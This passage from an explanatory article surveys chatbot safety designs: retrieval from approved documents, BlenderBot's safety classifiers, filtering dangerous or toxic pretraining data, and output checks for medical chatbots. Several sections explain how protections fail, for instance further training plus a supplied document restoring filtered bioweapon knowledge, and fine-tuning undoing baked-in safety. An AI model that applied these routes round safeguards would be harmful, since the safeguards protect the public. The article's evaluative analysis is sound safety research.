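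Members of the public have less knowledge to check the answers against. In early tests, some users of GOV.UK Chat believed its answers had to be right because they came from GOV.UK, or that they themselves would notice any mistakes. *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes how GDS responded by explaining hallucinations to people before they start using the chatbot. Users later told GDS they valued the links to the guidance, though this doesn't show how often they opened them.

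### What the document collection still protects

A chatbot that rewrites its sources still benefits from a good collection. The retriever cannot supply forum posts or outdated news articles that aren't in the collection, and when an editor corrects a page, later answers can use the correction. GDS filters out pages with personal information, so the retriever cannot pass them to the model.

A limited collection also makes it easier to decide when to decline a question. The Open Data Institute tested general language models with more than 22,000 prompts about British public services and found that they rarely declined to answer when they lacked the information and often went beyond official information. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that one model's answer wrongly required a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's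 birth certificate. GOV.UK Chat can compare a question with its pages and give a partial answer or none, although its model may still add information from its training.

Approval of a document's wording no longer applies once the model paraphrases it. A civil servant might have chosen "may" instead of "must" after consulting a lawyer, and the model can reverse that choice in its answer even though the approved page stays the same. As with Tessa's generated answers, a reliable source does not guarantee that the new text suits the person asking.

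GDS built GOV.UK Chat so that it can switch to newer models. The pages and links would carry over, but the 90% accuracy would need measuring again. In a test by Das and colleagues, with BM25 as the retriever and the same civil code, 8.3% of GPT-5's answers and 45.8% of Llama-3.1-8B's contained an unsupported claim. Replacing BM25 with E5, which searches by meaning, raised GPT-5's rate to 22.0% but lowered Mixtral-8x7B's from 41.1% to 13.7%. A team that changes the model or the retriever therefore has to test the new combination, even if the documents stay the same.

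## Vetting the training data: BlenderBot and filtered pretraining

An and colleagues found that a chatbot that works from approved documents can still include dangerous details from its training in an answer. Some developers therefore vet the text a model learns from. Most of that text goes into *pretraining*, the long first round of training in which a model learns to predict words. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses far less text.

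Even the most careful vetting of the training data is a soft constraint, because the model can still write sentences that do not appear in that data.

### One classifier, three uses

In 2020 Facebook, now Meta, had a chatbot, BlenderBot, that could talk about almost anything. Facebook had trained it on 1.5 billion examples of Reddit discussion and then on smaller sets of conversations written by paid workers. BlenderBot sometimes gave offensive replies, and *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) compares ways to prevent them. Three of these methods use a safety classifier, but at different points.

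In one training example, someone writes "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" and the reply is "I accept that I hate you too." The first method trains the chatbot on this example. During a conversation, a separate classifier checks both the user's message and the chatbot's reply, and if it flags either one, the software changes the subject to one of 1,087 safe topics. In the second method, filtering, the classifier finds the example before training and the software deletes it.

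The third method, which the researchers call *baked-in safety*, keeps the hostile message in the training data but replaces the reply with a change of subject ("How about we talk about Party City?"). The model is supposed to learn when to change the subject, so it needs no classifier during the conversation. Xu and colleagues tried this because anyone who downloads an open model can remove a separate classifier, and because a model trained without hostile messages may not learn how to answer them. Their models often copied the user's words, so they could repeat an insult back to the user.

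Paid workers tried to goad the chatbots into offensive replies. Xu and colleagues used most of these conversations to train a better classifier and kept 180 to test the chatbots, with three people judging each reply. Other workers read pairs of conversations and chose the chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time.

| Version of BlenderBot | Replies judged safe | Preferred to the unprotected version |
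|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 55.0% | – |
| Separate classifier | 87.2% | 45% |
| Separate classifier trained on the goading conversations | 94.4% | 47% |
| The same, plus a classifier for sensitive topics | 96.6% | 51% |
| Baked-in safety, added by fine-tuning | 75.6% | 46% |
| Baked-in safety from the start of pretraining | 68.3% | 45% |

None of the preferences differs significantly from 50%, so people found the safer chatbots about as engaging as the unprotected one. Changing the subject probably helped. When Xu and colleagues trained the chatbot to give a bland apology instead, people preferred the unprotected chatbot by 60% to 40%.

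The most informative comparison is between two uses of the same classifier. The version that used it as an outside check on replies scored 87.2%, while the version that used it to rewrite training examples scored 75.6%. The two highest scores are harder to interpret because their classifier was trained on conversations much like those in the test. They also differ by only four replies out of 180.

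Xu and colleagues did not test filtering this way. Because pretraining is expensive, they tried it only on models about a seventh of BlenderBot's size, and they used software to count the offensive replies to Reddit messages. The software flagged 15.9% of replies from the model without a safeguard. Deleting every flagged exchange from the training data left 70% of the data and lowered the rate to 5.8%. Deleting everything by people who often wrote offensive posts left only 30% of the data, but the rate was still 11.1%, because many other people are occasionally offensive.

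A small model with baked-in safety did far better at first, with 0.05% of its replies flagged, but it changed the subject so often that its word overlap with human replies fell by half. Fine-tuning on the friendly conversations stopped this but raised the flagged share to 13.2%, even though those conversations contained little offensive language. A developer who fine-tunes a safe model for an innocent purpose can therefore remove the safeguard without noticing. Mixing enough changes of subject into the fine-tuning data lowered the flagged share to 0.2%.

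The full-sized model with baked-in safety from the start changed the subject in 97.2% of its replies to Reddit messages, but never did so in ordinary conversations with people. Software that counts only offensive replies would rate the model almost perfect on Reddit, even though it rarely addressed what the messages said.

### Removing dangerous biology

BlenderBot's filter was meant to improve its manners. More recent projects use filters to keep a model from learning particular facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of open-weight models, where an outside check offers little protection because users can switch it off. The filter works in three steps:

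1. A language model extracts key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The resulting blocklist has about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the project.
2. Software searches more than 400 million documents for these terms. A document with fewer than two of them stays in the training data, which is the case for about 92% of the pretraining documents.
3. A classifier reads the remaining documents and decides which to remove.

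The strictest version skipped the third step and removed every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% of the documents there.

Like wordfilter, the blocklist catches harmless text, but a mistake matters less here because losing one harmless biology article from hundreds of millions of documents has little effect. However, O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

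They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on the same amount of text. The test questions covered harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so the researchers removed questions that models could answer without knowing any biology. The filtered models did no better than chance in a harder format, where the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Tests of common sense, text comprehension and subjects outside biology showed no clear loss.

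Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a smaller effect from a similar experiment at Anthropic. They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and accuracy on questions about harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to chance. An unofficial summary of the paper gives the accuracies as 33.7% before filtering and 30.8% after. If guessing scores 25%, the model's advantage over chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, so two thirds of it remained.

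Removing whole documents also discards their harmless parts. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. This removed as much medical ability as document filtering did, with less damage to other abilities. Filtering was more effective on larger models, and the largest learned medicine only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. This is encouraging for filtering the data of much larger models.

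### Later training and supplied documents

Fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse dangerous questions, but the model keeps the knowledge, and a fairly small amount of further training often makes it accessible again. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text. Circuit breaking soon stopped working when the model was trained further on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same training did not bring back dangerous knowledge in the filtered models, because they had not learned it in the first place.

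When trained on text about the removed subject, the filtered models also resisted learning it for more than ten times as long as models with the other safeguards, though they could still learn it eventually. O'Brien and colleagues say their test did not use very much training in absolute terms, and they expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing power.

Supplying a document gets around the filter much more easily. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, then tested the models on them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. They lacked particular facts but could still use text they were given, and a model that could not use an unfamiliar document would be useless for most other purposes.

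The same model is therefore safer alone than with a search engine, even though the model itself is unchanged. RAG can introduce errors, as it did in the legal research tools, and here it can also supply the knowledge that the developer removed. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at answering from the summaries, but no safeguard or combination of safeguards withstood further training followed by a supplied document.

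How much this weakness matters depends on the document. O'Brien and colleagues note that a user who can find the text through a search tool could also read it without the model. The model would add more if it explained a difficult paper or combined several. They also suggest that a company running the model on its own servers could use the weakness by giving only trusted users access to a database on the sensitive subject. Everyone else would use the model without that information.

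### Why an insult is harder to leave out than a fact

Suppose a museum's safe has the code 482913, and a filter removes every document that mentions it. A model trained on the remaining documents can only guess the code, with a one-in-a-million chance per guess. But if the developer wants the model never to write "Nobody would miss you" to a lonely user, deleting that sentence from the training data achieves little, because the words are common and the model can assemble the sentence from what it learned elsewhere.

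O'Brien and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why filtering worked on biology but has been less effective against toxic language. Scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, while rudeness, or a willingness to help with a harmful request, requires no precise knowledge. They present this explanation as speculation, but it fits the experiments so far fairly well.

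A model may even need examples of harm to recognise it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. They fine-tuned all of them to refuse harmful requests, and at that point the models almost always did. Then they trained them further on mathematics problems and measured how many harmful requests succeeded:

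| Pretraining data | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of mildly harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusing | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why something is harmful | 20.0% |
| The same, plus harm labels that steer the output | 8.4% |

Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Training on the cleanest data gave the worst result, but it was only five points worse than training on unfiltered data, so the evidence that the added material helps is more convincing than the evidence that filtering does harm.

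In the rewritten versions, a language model kept the information but explained its context. For instance, it turned a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism. The labels in the last row are special tokens inserted at random places in harmful text, so the model learns to predict a label near such text. When the finished model writes an answer, the software keeps several possible beginnings and calculates how likely the label is to come next after each one. It discards the half with the highest likelihood of a label and continues with the most probable beginning of the rest. Because it always keeps half, it continues with a harmful beginning if all of them are harmful.

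The labels had to be present from the start, as about 30% of harmful requests succeeded when the researchers introduced the labels only during fine-tuning. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) likewise found a benefit in adding safety material early, either from the beginning or after a fifth of pretraining. However, when O'Brien and colleagues tested some of Maini's models, the filtered versions did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones, and a series of harmful examples in the prompt could still mislead them.

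### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, to clean training data. Their reasoning starts from how a model represents ideas. A concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction *v* in the long list of numbers *h* that the model calculates as it reads and writes. *Steering* pushes the model away from that direction while it writes:

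*h*′ = *h* − *αv*

The strength of the push is *α*. If medicine has the direction *w*, and *v* and *w* both have length 1, the push also shifts the model's position on medicine by *α* times the dot product *v*·*w*. A push of 10 against toxicity shifts that position by 8 if the product is 0.8, which may garble the answer, but only by 1 if the product is 0.1. In a tiny test model, Li and colleagues found that a rare pattern overlapped less with the others when the training data contained more examples of it. They therefore expected a model trained on more toxic text to be easier to steer away from toxicity.

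They trained models with about a billion parameters, keeping the amount of clean text constant and varying the amount from 4chan. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher means more toxic:

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred replies | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
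| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

As expected, the toxic data made the untreated model worse. But every treatment in the table worked better on the model trained with toxic data than on the clean model. Strong steering made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, but weak steering did little harm and still gave a lower toxicity score than strong steering of the clean model. With more than 10% toxic data, steering became less effective again.

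These scores come from Perspective API, which did badly in Sun and colleagues' test of replies that are harmful only in context, so a low score indicates little more than inoffensive wording. Anyone who downloads the model can also leave out the steering, which gives them a more toxic model than if Li and colleagues had trained it on clean data.

Other evidence favours removal. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), researchers trained small models on a collection in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences clearly reduced the models' social bias and slightly hurt their performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance equally but reduced bias less, so the extra reduction came from removing the toxic content. Having a language model rewrite the toxic sentences slightly improved performance but reduced bias surprisingly little, perhaps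 because the rewriting model introduced its own biases.

Rewriting training data has had some success in reducing toxic vocabulary. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) shows that a capable general model can do the rewriting without special training. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), an older model, GPT2-XL, used far fewer toxic words after training on rewritten text. It also gave shorter answers to toxic prompts, and sometimes none. Counting toxic words does not show whether the remaining answers were appropriate.

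These studies measure different things, which explains part of the disagreement. A model can have less social bias because it never read hateful sentences and still be bad at refusing harmful requests. Rathi and Radford could still train their filtered models to behave as intended when asked about medicine, which complicates the idea that a model must know about a harm to respond to it properly. Perhaps a model can learn to decline a subject it knows little about, but needs more exposure to how people hurt each other to be tactful in conversation. Nobody seems to have tested that directly.

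O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace dangerous knowledge with false knowledge. They had a language model write incorrect versions of the biology documents and added them to the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the false text still taught the models enough about the subject's vocabulary to guess well.

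### Less likely is not impossible

If filtering lowers the chance of a harmful reply from one in 100 to one in 1,000, a chatbot that writes a million replies will still write about 1,000 harmful ones. Smart Reply, by contrast, could not produce any reply outside its list.

Xu and colleagues also tested a hard constraint, blocking listed words while BlenderBot generated its replies. The share of replies containing those words fell to zero, but the share that a classifier labeled offensive fell only from 10.0% to 9.1% with one word list and 7.9% with another. Baked-in safety offered no guarantee but cut the offensive share to 0.9%, largely because the model changed the subject.

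Image generators can produce unsafe pictures even when their training data has been strictly filtered. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), researchers trained models only on pictures that had passed a safety filter, and 13% to 23% of their output was still unsafe. Unsafe pictures that the filter missed could not explain this, since three other classifiers agreed that only 0.1% of the training pictures were unsafe. Later fine-tuning on only safe pictures raised the unsafe share further. Text models may behave differently, but Xu and colleagues saw much the same effect when friendly conversations undid BlenderBot's baked-in safety.

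Filtering also has limits when the aim is to remove knowledge. Anthropic, writing about an experimental alternative called GRAM, warns that some abilities with both good and bad uses may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them. Expert opinion has nevertheless become more favourable. In 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* noted that harmful training data sometimes helps safety and sometimes hurts it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that work on pretraining data can build strong safeguards, though experiments are expensive, slow and prone to error.

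In practice, developers combine methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and sensitive personal data out of the pretraining text. The developers then trained a second model specifically for safety and used it as one of two teachers for the final model.

A developer can reuse the filter and the cleaned text for the next model, but has to pretrain that model on filtered text to get the protection. A company that switches to another supplier's model loses the protection unless that supplier filtered its data in a similar way, which may be hard to find out. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked.

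## Patient-facing chatbots: outside checks that read the conversation

A company that builds a chatbot for patients often rents its language model from another company and has no control over the training data. It can still add an external check, which usually needs only the incoming and outgoing text and so works with almost any generator. The company can change the check on the day it hears of a bad answer, without retraining the generator. The check also covers questions with no approved reply, whereas Tessa's original script could only tell users that it had no answer yet.

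Covering unforeseen questions is very important in health because patients may ask about any symptom, medicine or worry. But they leave out facts a doctor would want, and a check can use only the facts it receives.

### Triage, draft, score, redraft

Nasarian, Neog and colleagues (2026), in *CareGuardAI*, describe a system that surrounds a language model with checks while it answers patients' medical questions:

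1. **Triage.** A small language model, Phi-3.5, assigns the question to one of six risk categories, such as requests for a prescription. Together with keyword rules, it also looks for signs that the patient is vulnerable, such as pregnancy.
2. **Screening.** If important details are missing, the program asks multiple-choice questions about them, for instance about the severity of the symptoms.
3. **Instructions.** Fixed rules turn the risk category and the patient's details into instructions such as "do not prescribe".
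4. **Draft.** GPT-4o-mini writes an answer under these instructions.
5. **Scoring.** Another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, gives the draft two scores from 1 to 5, one for clinical risk and one for the risk of hallucination.
6. **Decision.** The program releases the draft, sends it back with comments or blocks it.

If *S* is the clinical score and *H* the hallucination score, the rule for a draft *y* is:

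release *y* if *S*(*y*) ≤ 2 and *H*(*y*) ≤ 2

*H* is the higher of two scores, one for false or unsupported facts and one for faulty reasoning. A draft that scores 1 for facts and 3 for reasoning has an *H* of 3, so the program sends it back, although it would pass with the average score of 2.

In one example, a patient who is always thirsty suspects diabetes. The researchers fed in a bad draft telling her she most likely had type 2 diabetes, and it scored 4 on both scales. The revised answer explained that thirst has several possible causes and advised her to see a professional. It scored 2 and 1, so the program released it.

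The program allows up to three rewrites and then sends a refusal that refers the patient to a professional. The published algorithm is less clear about this last step. It scores each draft before rewriting it, so the third rewrite never gets a score. It then returns that rewrite and routes it to a "fallback or escalation protocol". A programmer who copied the algorithm would have to make sure the unscored rewrite never reached the patient.

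### What fell from 19.7% to 2.8%

Nasarian and colleagues tested the triage on PatientSafeBench, a set of 466 questions designed to draw unsafe answers from medical chatbots. They counted an answer as a violation if it diagnosed the patient, prescribed a medicine or encouraged something harmful without proper context. GPT-4o-mini's violation rate was 19.7% with a generic prompt and 2.8% with the triage model's instructions.

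| Type of question | GPT-4o-mini alone | With triage and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for a prescription | 57.7% | 11.3% |
| Invitations to diagnose | 30.3% | 0.0% |
| Harmful medical advice | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| Health misinformation | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Bias or stigma | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All 466 questions | 19.7% | 2.8% |

The two overall rates correspond to about 92 answers and 13 answers. Neither involves the scoring, the thresholds or the rewriting, so the comparison measures the effect of an external classifier that chooses instructions for the generator. Those instructions are a soft constraint, and GPT-4o-mini still broke the rule against prescribing in about one in nine answers to prescription requests.

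The test also lacks a comparison with GPT-4o-mini given a single fixed instruction not to prescribe or diagnose, without any triage. GPT-4o-mini alone got a generic prompt, so some of the improvement may come from that kind of instruction, which might have prevented many of the same violations by itself.

The definition of a violation is also strict. In the paper's opening example, a woman who is six months pregnant asks whether she can take aspirin. GPT-4o-mini alone told her to consult her healthcare provider, mentioned that doctors may recommend low-dose aspirin to women at risk of preeclampsia, and warned against regular or high doses. Nasarian and colleagues label this as prescribing medication and give it a clinical risk of 4. The preferred answer mentions unspecified risks and "specific circumstances" and refers her to her midwife or obstetrician. It is safer in that it gives her less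 to act on, but it is also less informative.

### When the check grades itself

Nasarian and colleagues report that 98.7% of the complete system's answers to the 466 questions met both thresholds, compared with 84.5% for GPT-4o-mini alone. The researchers measured success with the same scores the system used to decide whether to release an answer. So if Llama-3.1-8B missed a dangerous sentence, the system released it and the researchers counted the answer as safe.

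Some independent evidence about the hallucination score comes from a test on 200 medical questions, each with a true and a false answer. The score had an AUROC of 77%, meaning it rated a randomly chosen false answer as riskier than a randomly chosen true one about 77% of the time. It was worst at detecting false statements that sounded plausible, which are also hard for patients to detect. The researchers report that the full system released no answers that were clinically safe but hallucinated, but they used the same score to count them, so this is weak evidence that there were none.

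Some of the published figures also conflict. On the 200 questions, the system rewrote 60.5% of its answers when it used only the hallucination score but 0.5% when it used both scores, even though adding a second condition cannot reduce the number of drafts that fail. On the 466 questions, it blocked six answers but apparently rewrote only one, although it is supposed to try rewriting before it blocks. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how much rewriting helps.

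### The price in refusals and seconds

An answer took 13.8 seconds on average, about three seconds longer than one from GOV.UK Chat. Two of the three models ran on a powerful graphics processor, so answers would probably take longer at a clinic with cheaper hardware.

The system blocked 1.3% of its answers on PatientSafeBench, but this understates how often patients would get no help, because an answer that declines to advise and recommends a doctor passes both thresholds and counts as released. With the triage model's instructions, GPT-4o-mini declined 98.9% of the requests it was supposed to decline, compared with 82.4% without them. Nasarian and colleagues did not measure how often it declined harmless questions. They acknowledge that the system may send low-risk patients to a doctor unnecessarily, which costs money and takes up appointments.

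In one example, a parent asks what to give a child with a fever of 101°F. The draft answer gave doses of two medicines without asking the child's age or weight. The revised answer removed the doses and explained that the right use depends on both. A pharmacist would have asked for the age and weight and then given the dose. CareGuardAI can ask such questions, but it responds to signs of high risk by making its instructions stricter, so extra information more often leads to caution than to a more useful answer.

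### Sending a prewritten reply without calling the model

*Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (Hasan, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes CareConnect, a chatbot that books, changes and cancels medical appointments. Before calling GPT-4o, the software compares each message with patterns for the most dangerous requests: emergencies, requests for medical advice and requests for a diagnosis. If one matches, the software sends the patient a prewritten reply instead of passing the message to the model.

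This combines an external control with a built-in constraint. Pattern matching checks the input, and after a match the patient can only receive a reply that people wrote in advance. The software does not call GPT-4o in these cases, so a cleverly worded message cannot make GPT-4o omit the emergency advice.

The guarantee depends on the match. Suppose that one of the patterns is simply "chest pain":

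| Message | Match? | What the patient receives |
|---|---|---|
| "I have chest pain." | Yes | The emergency reply |
| "It feels like someone is standing on my chest." | No | Whatever GPT-4o writes |
| "I need to move my appointment at the chest pain clinic." | Yes | The emergency reply instead of a new appointment |

The pattern has the same weakness as a blocklist, because the developers cannot list every way of describing a heart attack. CareConnect has patterns only for English and Arabic, so an emergency described in French would probably go to GPT-4o, whose instructions to stay within its role are only a soft constraint. Patients can also speak to the chatbot, and a transcription error could prevent a match.

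CareConnect passed 144 of 150 safety scenarios (96%). With a test of this size, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 8.5%. Hasan and colleagues don't describe the six failures, though a missed stroke is much worse than an unnecessary refusal. They sort all 56 failures in the full test of 680 scenarios into scheduling conflicts, lost context, misread dates and rare cases such as malformed input, and none of these categories obviously includes a missed emergency. The scenarios were also synthetic, and real patients may describe their symptoms less predictably.

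CareConnect's median response time was 2.2 seconds, but its task is easier than CareGuardAI's. CareConnect is a booking service, so it can refuse every request for medical advice and still be useful, which isn't possible for a chatbot that answers medical questions.

Torkian and Zhou (2026) present another chatbot with a predefined emergency message in *A Safety-First Gateway Architecture for Trusted Public Health Resource Navigation*. It helps people in South Carolina find maternal and child health resources. Its emergency handling consists of instructions to GPT-4o and a response policy, so the message may depend on GPT-4o following its instructions. The system returned the message in the one emergency scenario they report, which is too little to estimate how often it would fail.

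GPT-4o would probably recognise "someone is standing on my chest" as an emergency, which a list of patterns might miss. A developer could combine both designs by having a separate language model decide whether a message describes an emergency and having ordinary software send the prewritten reply. This would guarantee the wording of the reply, although the model could still misclassify the message.

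### Checks that read a written policy

Most safety classifiers learn from thousands of examples that people have labeled as safe or unsafe. The classifier never receives the rules the labelers followed, and if those rules change, someone has to label new examples and train it again.

*A Framework for Real-time Safeguarding the Text Generation of Large Language Model* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) avoids training the check by giving it examples of forbidden text. While a language model writes, the check compares the most promising continuations with the examples and rejects any that are too similar. On a test of toxic language, this lowered the average toxicity score by 29.7% compared with the best earlier method. It would suit medical advice less well, because "take ibuprofen" and "do not take ibuprofen" are very similar sentences. The check must also run inside the generation process,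 so a company could not easily use it with a rented model.

A written rule can express the difference between those two sentences. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that take a policy and a text, reason about how the policy applies, and return a judgement. The text can be a user's message, a reply or a whole conversation. A clinic could write the rule "Do not recommend a dose to anyone who may be pregnant" and apply it the same day.

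OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three tests. In the first, the models applied several policies to each text at once, and a result counted as correct only if every judgement was right. The other two tests came from older public collections and were scored with F1.

| Model | Several policies, all correct | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
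|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The larger model could have scored 46.3% even if it was right about most policies. If it judged ten policies independently and was right about each 92.6% of the time, it would get all ten right in about 46% of cases. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the accuracy for a single policy is unknown. None of the three tests concerned medical advice to patients.

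OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than its policy-reading models, which are also slow and use a lot of computing power. In some launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning with a similar internal tool. To save time, it has the tool examine only text that small classifiers identify as being on subjects such as self-harm, so the tool never examines text those classifiers miss.

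The models write out their reasoning, which can help a developer find an ambiguous rule. But the reasoning may include invented content that does not reflect the policy, so a plausible explanation does not prove that the model applied the policy correctly.

A user's message can also contain instructions meant to mislead the check. When OpenAI tried to trick the models into writing a forbidden phrase, the larger one resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%. OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, a use it advises against, so the results only suggest how they might behave as classifiers.

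Policies for patients need exceptions, which make them harder to apply. A clinic might forbid all dosing advice, then allow it for common painkillers, then forbid it again for patients with kidney disease. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on policies of this sort, using 1,000 conversations and about 21 rules per policy. The best model, GPT-5.5, identified exactly the right set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone. That fell to 35.3% when rules had exceptions and conditions, and to 12.9% when the policies also used invented concepts.

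One wrong judgement makes the whole result count as wrong, as in OpenAI's test. A chatbot may only need to know whether an answer breaks any rule, which is easier than getting every judgement right. But a check that misses an exception for kidney disease could still let through an answer with the wrong dose.

OpenAI has since introduced ready-made rules for gpt-oss-safeguard in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). *AdaGuard* (2026), a newer policy-reading model from other researchers, keeps the trusted policy separate from the untrusted conversation, which should make it harder for a user to slip in new rules. Its 4-billion-parameter version correctly judged whether an AI agent had broken a policy in 89.3% of cases on one benchmark and 71.8% on another, DynaBench. Zhang and colleagues point out that many of DynaBench's rules are general instructions such as "Never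 use emojis", so neither model's published scores show how well it would protect patients.

### What the check has to know about the patient

OpenAI's rules for teenagers help only if the chatbot has some way of telling that the user is a teenager. Many medical rules similarly depend on facts that appear in neither the question nor the answer:

| Contextual knowledge | An answer that depends on it | Where a system might get it |
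|---|---|---|
| Age | Taking aspirin for a fever, which can be dangerous for children | A screening question |
| Pregnancy | Taking ibuprofen for back pain | A screening question |
| Diagnoses | Drinking more water, which can harm some kidney patients | The medical record |
| Other medicines | Taking ibuprofen along with a blood thinner | The medical record or a medicine list |
| Severity and duration of symptoms | Resting and waiting a few days | A follow-up question |
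| Earlier messages | Taking another tablet after reaching the daily limit | The whole conversation |
| Who the patient is | Giving an adult's dose when the user is asking about her son | A follow-up question |
| Local services | Calling a crisis line that serves another country | The user's location |
| Access to care | Seeing a family doctor when the user has none | A screening question |

CareGuardAI's screening covers several of these, including age group, pregnancy, medical history and access to care. But a benchmark has no patients to answer the screening questions, and Nasarian and colleagues don't explain how they supplied the replies. The 2.8% is therefore weak evidence about whether real patients would understand the questions or answer them truthfully.

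Collecting more facts also creates a privacy risk. Torkian and Zhou's chatbot lets people remain anonymous and asks them not to enter identifying information, but they can still type in details of their health. The prototype doesn't automatically remove these details, limit how long they are kept or set formal rules for who may read the logs. Collecting less information would reduce the risk of a leak but would also make less information available for the checks.

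### One answer, two patients

Suppose Anna and Ben each ask a chatbot, "What should I do in this heat?" It tells them both, "Drink a glass of water every hour, even if you are not thirsty." Anna is 30 and healthy, so the advice is reasonable for her. Ben's kidneys have failed, and his doctor has told him to drink very little between dialysis sessions. If he follows the chatbot's advice, fluid may build up in his body and make it hard for him to breathe.

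An output check receives the question *x* and the answer *y* and returns a decision *g*(*x*, *y*). Anna and Ben have the same *x* and *y*, so the check returns the same decision for both. A more accurate classifier would not help, because nothing in its input distinguishes the two patients. A fact-check would not help either, because the advice is correct for most people.

If 1,000 people ask the question and five have a fluid limit, accepting the answer puts those five at risk, while rejecting it leaves the other 995 without useful advice. Doing better requires changing what the check receives or what the answer says.

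The chatbot could ask whether the user has heart or kidney disease and pass the reply to both the generator and the check. It could also add "unless a doctor has told you to limit your fluids" to its advice, which would make one answer suitable for both patients, provided Ben reads it. This condition works better than Tessa's disclaimers because it identifies the people who should ignore the advice, and Ben already knows he is one of them. It would not protect someone with an undiagnosed kidney problem.

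### Where a clinician can step in

CareGuardAI operates without clinicians, which Nasarian and colleagues list as a limitation. They propose that clinicians help improve the triage and label finished answers as safe or unsafe, so that developers can adjust the thresholds. This feedback would improve later answers but would not stop a bad answer when it is generated.

To stop a mistake from reaching the patient, a clinician would have to read each answer first. The patient would then wait for the clinician, possibly overnight, instead of 14 seconds. If the clinician reads the answers afterwards, the patient gets a quick reply but may act on it before anyone notices a mistake. OpenAI sometimes runs its internal safety tool this way, letting the user continue while the check is still running. A late warning may still come in time if a conversation is slowly becoming dangerous, but it may not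 if a single answer gives the wrong dose.

A clinician who read only Ben's question and the chatbot's answer would also approve the answer. Human supervision helps with missing context only if the clinician can open Ben's record or contact him, so a hospital that plans to rely on supervision has to give its clinicians that access.

### What to measure again

A company that replaces the generator can keep the check, its thresholds and its written policy. Nasarian and colleagues designed their system so that developers can replace any of its models, but they tested it with only one generator. The 2.8% depends on how well GPT-4o-mini follows the triage instructions, and another model might follow them better or worse. A new generator may also make different mistakes. If its false statements sound more plausible, the hallucination score could miss more of them, even if the generator makes fewer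 mistakes overall.

The company would therefore need clinicians to grade a sample of the new answers, including some that the check has blocked, without relying on the system's own scores. CareConnect's prewritten replies and the messages that trigger them would stay the same whatever model the developers used, but the developers would have to test how the new model responds to emergencies that match no pattern.

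The check also needs retesting after a policy change, even though the change requires no training. A new exception can alter how the model applies older rules, so the company should keep a set of graded conversations and run all of them through the check after every change.

A change in the patients using a chatbot is easier to overlook because the software stays the same. If a dialysis clinic starts using a general health website's chatbot, the advice to drink a glass of water every hour may be wrong for nearly every user instead of five in 1,000, but the check would accept it as often as before.
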